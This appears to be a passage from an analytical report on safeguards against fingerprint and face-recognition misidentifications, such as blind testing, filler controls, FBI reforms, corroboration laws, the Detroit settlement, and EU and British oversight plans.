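| Adoption, with no measured effect on errors | Blind proficiency tests, recording the probe's features first, the FBI Laboratory's reforms, duties to disclose errors, "lead only" rules, the Detroit settlement, corroboration laws, disclosure to the defence |
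| Not yet in force | Federal Rule of Evidence 707, the EU's two-person check, Britain's new watchdog |

A safeguard whose effect has not been measured may still reduce errors. Some would cost little and address a known cause of error, which can be reason enough to adopt them.

### Blind proficiency tests in Houston

Most forensic laboratories tell examiners when they are being tested, so examiners know to be careful. The Houston Forensic Science Center also runs blind tests. Its quality staff invent a case, prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it as if it came from the police. The centre submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

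*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports that examiners received 376 prints in 144 invented cases over about two and a half years and made no false identifications. That is reassuring, but even if every print had given them a chance to make a false identification, a true error rate of 0.8% would still produce none about 5% of the time.

The tests also showed that when the person who left the print was in the database, the search returned that person only 41.7% of the time. A black-box study would miss these failed searches because the researchers give examiners the pairs to compare.

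Blind tests measure errors, but these studies don't show whether the tests reduced errors among Houston's examiners. Blind testing could help a laboratory find an unusually error-prone examiner, like the one in the newer FBI fingerprint study. A police force could test its face searches similarly by submitting stills of volunteers and counting how often its reviewers name the wrong person.

### Blind verification

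In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. The FBI-Noblis study suggests that a second examination can catch many mistakes, although some close non-matches fool a large share of examiners.

The study shows that a second examination is valuable, but not how much of that value depends on the examination being blind. Measuring that requires comparing verifiers who know the first answer with verifiers who don't. Langenberg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tried this in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* by telling some participants what another examiner had supposedly concluded. Novices tended to follow a wrong answer. Experienced examiners became more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions and making fewer errors than those who had been told nothing.

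This is evidence that not every verifier copies the first examiner. But examiners in an experiment may suspect that they have been given a wrong answer on purpose. They would have less reason to suspect this at work when a respected colleague hands them an identification, as happened in the Mayfield case. Blind verification is still safer, because the first examiner's answer contains no information about the print itself.

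### Recording the probe's features first

In *linear sequential unmasking*, examiners record what they see in the trace before they look at anyone's known print. They can revise their notes later but must record the changes. This addresses one cause of the Mayfield error, in which an examiner took features from Mayfield's print and then "found" them in the trace.

In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison* (2015), Ulery and colleagues asked 170 examiners to mark the features of a trace before and after seeing a known print. The examiners added or removed features in 90.3% of the comparisons that ended in an identification. In the study's one false identification, the examiner added almost all of the matching features after seeing the known print.

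One error can't establish a pattern, and an examiner can be right to add a feature after seeing the known print, because a clear print can help them notice a real feature in a smudged trace. A rule against all changes would therefore lose some correct identifications. A better rule is to give late additions less weight, as the Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* recommended to the FBI after the Mayfield case.

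The FBI Laboratory now requires examiners to finish and document their analysis of a trace before they see any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). Some other laboratories didn't require this order. Comparing error rates between the two kinds of laboratory could help show whether the requirement reduces errors, though the laboratories may also differ in training and in the cases they take.

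Making the extra record takes time, and most of that time is wasted when a database search identifies nobody, which happens often. For a face search, though, the reviewer could note a scar or the shape of an ear in a minute or two.

### Adding fillers to the comparison

In the *filler-control method*, an examiner compares a trace with the suspect's print and several *fillers*, which are prints from people known to be innocent. As in a police line-up, the examiner does not know which print is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that this is a mistake. Supporters also expected this feedback to make examiners less overconfident.

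*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this idea, one with 347 undergraduates and one with 105 forensic science students. After a short training video, each participant judged eight traces, half of which matched the suspect's print. One group compared each trace with the suspect's print alone. The other group also saw three filler prints and learned of their mistake whenever they picked a filler.

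| | Undergraduates: suspect only | Undergraduates: with fillers | Forensic students: suspect only | Forensic students: with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect: picked the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Guilty suspect: picked a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| Innocent suspect: picked the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Innocent suspect: picked a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |

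A match with the suspect was stronger evidence of guilt when the comparison included fillers. The likelihood ratio for such a match rose from 1.9 (67.7% divided by 35.7%) to 2.9 among undergraduates and from 2.2 to 4.6 among forensic students. If half of all suspects are guilty, fillers raise the share of these matches that are correct from 65% to 74% for undergraduates and from 69% to 82% for forensic students.

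This happened because most of the wrong choices were fillers. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates who saw fillers picked somebody in 73% of comparisons, about twice as often as the group without fillers, but they picked the suspect in only 13%. The laboratory knows that the fillers are wrong, so it can discard those choices.

Using fillers also made it harder to clear innocent people. Without fillers, undergraduates were twice as likely to answer "no match" when the suspect was innocent as when he was guilty, but only 1.3 times as likely with fillers. They also missed many more guilty suspects when fillers were used.

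Fillers also made calibration worse. When participants who saw fillers declared a match, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. Without fillers, undergraduates were almost perfectly calibrated on average, and forensic students were slightly underconfident. The researchers suggest that fillers make the task harder and that people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks. Feedback showed no sign of improving calibration, but participants judged only eight traces and received feedback only when they picked a filler. A programming error also gave the two groups slightly different instructions for rating their confidence.

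These two results seem to conflict because they count different errors. The calibration figures include matches with fillers, which a jury would never hear about. If only matches with the suspect count, undergraduates who were at least 91% confident were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The difference was even larger among forensic students, but there were so few of them that it could be due to chance.

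Professional examiners would probably gain much less, because they rarely make false identifications. At a false positive rate of 0.2% per comparison, an examiner who checks three fillers per case would wrongly identify one in about 1 of every 170 cases. A busy laboratory could learn something about its own error rate from this, but it would have to make three extra comparisons per trace.

The fillers must also resemble the trace as closely as the suspect's print does, or the suspect will stand out. In these experiments, all the prints from innocent people were close non-matches from a database search. A laboratory that found its suspect through a search would need to take its fillers from the same kind of search.

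### What the FBI Laboratory changed after 2004

The examiners who misidentified Mayfield had not broken any specific FBI rule. The rules filled 11 pages, many of them repetitive, and did not address most of the examiners' mistakes. Some FBI briefings attributed the identification to "human error", but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that this explained little, because four examiners had made the same error.

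The FBI assembled seven teams of outside experts and staff from its other units, who examined 41 issues. The Inspector General then made 18 recommendations, including these:

- An examiner who explains away a difference must be as certain of the explanation as of the identification itself. A merely plausible explanation is not enough.
- When another laboratory disagrees, the FBI should understand why and give the print to new examiners.
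- Examiners who can't decide should report "inconclusive".

The last of these would have changed what examiners usually did when they couldn't decide, which was to go back and declare the trace to be of "no value". The laboratory then discarded the trace, and investigators never learned that the examiner had been unable to exclude a particular person.

The FBI's teams also wanted to abolish a rule requiring a supervisor to review any identification based on fewer than 12 points, and the Inspector General agreed. That rule would not have caught the Mayfield error, because the examiner had charted 15 points.

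In a 2011 follow-up, the Inspector General found "significant progress" on most of the recommendations. The FBI had rewritten its procedures and training materials and begun research into objective criteria for an identification. But several of the most important recommendations depended on that research, and the laboratory had still not carried them out seven years after the error. It made some other changes only during the Inspector General's review, which suggests that the review helped.

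The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General checked whether the FBI had adopted the changes, not whether its examiners made fewer mistakes. Nobody had run a suitable test of the examiners before 2004, so there was no earlier error rate to compare against. The risk had also grown with the size of the FBI's gallery, which held the prints of 47 million people when a search returned Mayfield as a candidate. By 2011, the criminal file alone held more than 67 million.

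### Duties to disclose and correct errors

A laboratory may prefer to fix an error quietly, which doesn't help a prisoner whose conviction depended on it. Texas created its Forensic Science Commission in 2005 to investigate alleged negligence and misconduct in forensic work, and laboratories must report their own serious cases to it. The commission can't rule on guilt, but since 2013 a separate Texas law has allowed prisoners to challenge a conviction when new science undermines the evidence.

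In 2015 the FBI told laboratories about small errors in the population data they used to calculate DNA statistics. After Texas laboratories offered to redo the calculations, it emerged that some had made a more serious error by using outdated methods for mixed samples. Some matches became much weaker when the laboratories applied current methods. A defendant would have had little chance of finding this problem alone, but the commission helped organise a statewide review of the affected cases.

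The number of errors disclosed does not show whether a duty to disclose them reduces errors. If a laboratory reports five errors one year and ten the next, it may be making more mistakes or hiding fewer. Blind tests would help distinguish the two, because an outside body could compare the errors the tests reveal with those the laboratory reports.

Disclosure duties also work best when a laboratory can take responsibility. In a face search, one police force may run the software, another may choose the candidate and a third may make the arrest. The agencies involved in Robert Dillon's arrest each pointed to a safeguard that another should have applied, so a duty to report the error would need to be assigned to a specific agency.

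### When the "lead only" rule existed and failed

The most common police safeguard is the rule that a face search result is only an investigative lead. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least five people after such searches despite this kind of rule or warning.

| Person | Rule or warning | Other evidence police relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | The report of his match said it was a lead and not probable cause | Someone who had seen only the video picked him from a line-up |
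| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | Police department rule | The restaurant manager picked him from a line-up |
| Beau Burgess, Orlando | Police department rule | A hotel employee picked him from a line-up |
| Jason Killinger, Reno | The officer testified that an arrest required corroboration | None, according to the same testimony |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florence, Kentucky | Police department rule, according to his complaint | None, he alleges |

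Right on Crime, a group that campaigns for changes to criminal justice, describes Burgess's case. Orlando police were looking for a man who had given a false identity during a dispute at a hotel. They searched with the FACES system, which returned a decades-old police photograph of Burgess. His timecard showed he had been at work 70 miles away. The police first told a local news outlet that they had not used face recognition, but an internal investigation later found they had.

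Under Orlando's rule, police must act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search result. A line-up adds little after a face search, because the witness may choose the same lookalike that the search did. An officer could still easily think that the witness's choice satisfies the rule.

In Killinger's case, police didn't have a line-up. The arresting officer took full responsibility in a January 2026 deposition and said the arrest should never have happened, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

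These five cases can't show how often the rule fails, because nobody records the arrests avoided when a detective drops a candidate for lack of other evidence. But they do show two weaknesses. Officers may ignore the rule, as in Reno, so a supervisor or prosecutor should have to check for other evidence before anyone requests a warrant. Officers may also follow the rule but treat a line-up as corroboration, so it has to define what counts as corroboration.

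British police have the first problem as well, as their inspectorate found in 2026.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to rules that address both weaknesses. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a search followed by a line-up. They may not hold that line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of face recognition, including higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

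The settlement's rules are stricter than the Constitution, at least as one federal judge has applied it. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a carjacking victim picked her from a line-up that followed a face search. The judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. Insurance Journal reported that the officer had not immediately known of anything that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Under the settlement, police would have needed other evidence against Woodruff before showing her photograph to the victim.

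The record since the settlement is encouraging but very limited. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists three Detroit arrests, the last in February 2023, and the ACLU had added no later Detroit arrest to its count by June 2026. But at the earlier rate of three known arrests in the five years before the settlement, only about 1.2 would be expected in the next two years, so there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none even if the settlement had changed nothing. Some wrongful arrests also take years to become public.

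The audit is a better test because auditors can look at cases nobody has complained about. To show whether the rules work, the city would also need to publish how many candidates its detectives dropped for lack of other evidence and how many of the people it arrested turned out to be innocent.

### State laws requiring corroboration

Several states have put a version of the "lead only" rule into law. Washington, Maine, Alabama and Colorado do not let police establish probable cause with a face search alone. A defence lawyer can make more use of a law than of an internal policy, but the word "alone" leaves the same gap as in Orlando. Maryland's 2024 law is somewhat stricter, because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.

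In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) also discusses laws that limit face searches to serious or violent crimes, and proposes a special warrant for the searches themselves. Limiting searches to these crimes would reduce the number of searches and therefore probably the number of wrong matches. It wouldn't make any one match more reliable, and a person wrongly accused of a serious crime has more to lose.

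In 2026, Florida legislators proposed two bills that would have barred police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they had another reason to suspect the person. Dillon and Burgess might both have avoided arrest under such a law. Neither bill received a hearing. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

Researchers cannot yet learn much from comparing wrongful arrests in states with and without these laws, because too few cases are known. A state could instead require police to record each search, the other evidence they had, and the outcome.

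### What the defence and the courts can check

If police arrest the wrong person, a defence lawyer may be able to expose the mistake by examining the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a search in New Jersey had found no match for an armed robber. Detectives then turned to the New York police, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked his photograph. A New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of the software and its error rates, the probe image and any changes to it, the other candidates, and the analyst's qualifications.

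These details could change how a jury sees a match, for example if an analyst had edited the picture or another candidate had a higher score. But the ruling applies too late to prevent the arrest, and it helps only defendants who know about the search. Miami's police and prosecutors told very few defendants about the searches.

A judge who decides on a warrant could prevent a wrongful arrest if the police are candid. Dillon's lawyers argue that no reasonable judge would have found probable cause if the application had included the facts that police left out. Whether or not they are right, a complete application would have let the judge weigh those facts before Dillon went to jail.

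Leaving such facts about a face search out of a warrant application does not automatically invalidate the warrant. In *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland murder case, the trial judge excluded a gun that police said was the murder weapon, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. An appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025 and sent the case back. The trial judge had not decided whether police had misled the court deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application was enough for a warrant, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

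*Osorio v. Kilmer*, the Kentucky ruling of November 2026, could give officers a stronger personal reason to look for other evidence. The detective had asked the judge to dismiss Osorio's suit, partly on the grounds of qualified immunity, which usually protects officials from paying damages if they haven't violated clearly established law. The judge refused to grant him immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech.

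The ruling lets Osorio continue his case but doesn't establish that the detective did what Osorio alleges. Other courts may disagree with it. If they follow it, an officer who relies on a match alone will risk personal liability, but Woodruff's case suggests that an officer who adds a line-up may not. Officers could therefore respond by holding more line-ups instead of looking for better evidence.

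Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, including reliable methods and sufficient data. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would do little to prevent most of the wrongful arrests described here. If police treat a match as a lead, prosecutors don't offer it as evidence at trial, so nobody has to show that the software was reliable. Most federal rules of evidence also don't apply to warrant applications. The rule could matter more for software whose output reaches the jury, such as a DNA program, but prosecutors usually present such output through an expert already.

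### The EU's two-person check

The European Union's AI Act prohibits acting on an identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule covers searches of recorded images as well as live cameras. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment postponed it along with other rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So there are no results yet.

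A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each would accept 40% of the innocent lookalikes that a search returns. If their errors were independent, both would accept 16%. But if 70% of reviewers would accept each lookalike in the more convincing half, and only 10% would accept each of the others, both would accept 25%. The second review would still remove more than a third of the errors. It would remove fewer if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer, so police should interpret "separately" to mean without that knowledge.

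### Britain's plans

On 4 November 2026, the British government announced plans for a new law and an independent watchdog to cover police use of face recognition and similar technologies. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias, according to the Home Office.

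A single watchdog should make it clearer who is responsible. At least seven bodies now have oversight roles, including the police inspectorate, the data protection regulator and the Forensic Science Regulator. The Home Office's *Options assessment* calls this arrangement a "patchwork". The government intends the new body to take over and expand existing oversight roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

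William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the government's plans for facial recognition but said they lacked important details. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which protections will be in the law and which only in the code, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament.

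Part of the plan seems designed for live cameras. Under the proposed law, police could use face recognition only if they believe wanted people may be in the area, a test that makes little sense for a search of stored photographs. The new algorithm, which forces can begin using in 2027, is more likely to help with those searches. The Home Office calls the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias", although the police inspectorate still found a higher risk of false matches for people from ethnic minorities.

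Testing an algorithm before police adopt it won't be enough if they can later choose a setting that makes it less accurate. Police chiefs did this in 2024, when they reversed a threshold increase that had greatly reduced bias. The watchdog would need to approve the threshold as well as the software, and to know when a force changes the threshold.

In its announcement, the government cited figures on what face recognition achieves, including 173 arrests during a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon and a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the year before. It did not say how many people police had wrongly arrested or questioned after a search of stored images. If the watchdog started counting these cases before the new rules take effect, it could find out whether the rules work.
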